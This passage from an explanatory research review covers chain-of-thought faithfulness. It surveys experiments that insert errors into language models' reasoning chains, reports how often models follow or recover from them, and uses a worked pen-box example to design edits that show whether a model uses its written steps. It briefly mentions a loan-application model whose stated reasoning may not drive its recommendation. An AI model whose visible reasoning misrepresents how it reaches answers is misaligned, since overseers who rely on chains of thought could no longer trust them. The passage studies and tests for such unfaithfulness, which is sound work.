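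Their three models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which had training for reasoning. The questions came from GSM8K, the knowledge test MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table also shows each model's normal accuracy on the full set of questions:

| Model | Measure | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Normal accuracy | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
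| Gemma | Wrong answer after the edit | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama | Normal accuracy | 55.3% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| Llama | Wrong answer after the edit | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek | Normal accuracy | 38.5% | 52.4% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek | Wrong answer after the edit | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama were more likely to follow an error on tasks where their normal accuracy was lower. DeepSeek followed far fewer errors, even on tasks where its normal accuracy was low, so task difficulty isn't the only influence.

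The first comparison mixed difficulty with the kind of edit. On GSM8K, the researchers changed numbers or operations, while on the other two sets they inserted false statements. They therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma:

| Edit | GSM8K | Hard arithmetic problems from BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of edit did more damage on the harder problems. Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8% of the variation it explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit. The 0.8% is an average over all the tasks, so it understates how much the kind of edit can matter. On the hard arithmetic problems, changing a number did 46 points more damage than inserting a false statement.

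The best evidence for the effect of difficulty comes from within MMLU, where the question format and the edits were the same for every subject. Gemma's rate of wrong answers after an edit ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. The overall figure for BBH is less reliable. Two people who checked a random sample by hand found that errors had propagated in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% according to the original labels. They found rates of 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same but the differences shrank.

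None of the seven kinds of edit was harmless, so some failures on hard questions may have come from fragile chains that any change would have disrupted. Tao and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by also deleting irrelevant text. Rewording the steps before the cut without changing their meaning would provide a similar control here.

A wrong answer also doesn't show that the model reasoned from the false step. One edit inserted the claim that the answer was clearly option B. A model that then chose B might have reasoned from this claim or just repeated it. Wrong continuations reused more of the inserted words than right ones, so the edits influenced the models, but either reasoning or repetition could explain this.

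On GSM8K, Gemma followed only 3.9% of the errors, while Liu's two most susceptible models copied a wrong number more than 90% of the time. Differences between the studies probably explain this gap. Liu changed the stated answer and made the model respond immediately. Jia and Mu changed an intermediate step, gave the model room to recalculate, and used models several times larger. There is therefore no single measure of how much a model depends on its chain, even on one benchmark.

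Jia and Mu call the chain decorative when the model ignores an error in it. The chain could still be an accurate account, because a model might do the same steps internally and write them down as it goes. They acknowledge this and limit their claim to whether the written words affect the answer.

### Recovering from an edit

Models trained to reason usually recover from errors in their chains. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine such models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve. They inserted random characters, unrelated text, false facts or wrong steps at five points in the chain, and sampled eight continuations each time. In most cases, at least five of the eight still reached the right answer for nearly every problem.

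The models responded to the edits. Some insertions more than tripled the length of the chain, and the models often wrote expressions of doubt such as "wait" before recovering. Rewording the chain without changing its meaning removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy, which supports the concern that the chains are fragile.

A model that recovers from a corrupted chain may have repaired the chain or solved the question from scratch. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) separated these possibilities by removing the question, leaving only the corrupted chain. Models, especially larger ones, still reached right answers. They must have used the chain, unless they recognised a familiar problem from it and remembered the answer.

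Editing a chain could also change a model's behaviour because the model detects the edit. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that reasoning models were only slightly good at detecting such changes and struggled to identify what had changed. This makes the concern less serious, but a model might still respond to an edit that it can't report when asked.

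Reading a model's internal activations may not remove the need for edits. A classifier that seems to find an intermediate result there may be detecting the numbers that went into it, not a value the model calculated. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) found that even irrelevant numbers and colour words from the question leave traces in the activations just before the answer.

A value can also be present without being used, so here too, only changing the model's working can show what it uses. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country that contains a given city, so the model had to identify a country that it never wrote down. The country could be read from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with 92% to 100% accuracy. But replacing that whole state with one from another prompt, in the layers tested, didn't change the answer. Replacing the information about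 the country at an earlier point did.

### Choosing an edit that separates the explanations

An invented example shows which edits are informative. A shop has 6 boxes of 8 pens and sells 12 pens. The correct chain is 6 × 8 = 48, then 48 − 12 = 36, and the answer is 36. A model given this chain might copy the stated answer, calculate from the written steps, or ignore the chain and solve the question itself. All three produce 36. The edits below make some of them differ:

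| Edited chain | Copies the last number | Calculates from the written steps | Ignores the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 12 = 40, answer 40 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| 6 × 8 = 50, 50 − 12 = 36, answer 36 | 36 | 38 | 36 |
| 6 × 8 = 50, 50 − 12 = 40, answer 40 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| 6 × 8 = 50, with the rest removed | 50 | 38 | 36 |

A tester can distinguish whether a model copies the stated answer, calculates from the steps, or ignores the chain by changing an earlier step and the stated answer to inconsistent values, or by changing the step and removing the rest of the chain. Changing only the stated answer identifies only copying, and changing only an earlier step identifies only calculation, because in each case the other two behaviors produce the same result.

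The tester has to record the actual answer, because scoring it as right or wrong would count 38, 40 and 50 all as wrong. The model also needs to be able to finish the calculation. The tester can check this by giving it the correct chain, cut at the same point (6 × 8 = 48). If the model can't get from there to 36, its failure to answer 38 on the edited version is weak evidence that it ignores the steps.

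A model that notices that 6 × 8 isn't 50 will answer 36, and so will one that ignores the chain and relies on the question. Removing the question distinguishes the two, provided that the chain still contains the 6, the 8 and the 12, because only the model that corrects the error can then reach 36. Contamination audits remove the chain instead, which shows whether the model can answer without it but not whether it normally does.

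An experimenter could also test the loan-application model this way, since it usually gave the same recommendation when the application changed but its old chain was kept. The experimenter would reverse the chain's reasons while keeping its conclusion, then reverse the conclusion while keeping the reasons.

For the letter puzzle, a trained model might write that a leads to b, b leads to c and c leads to d, so the answer is d. The experimenter could leave the prompt intact but change the last link to "c leads to e" and the stated answer to f. If the model then answered f, that would mean it copies the stated answer, while e would mean it follows the written links. An answer of d would mean it went back to the rules in the prompt and used either the chain there or the direct rule. Giving the same edited chains to the model before it trained on puzzles would show whether training changed this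 behaviour or the model already copied stated answers.
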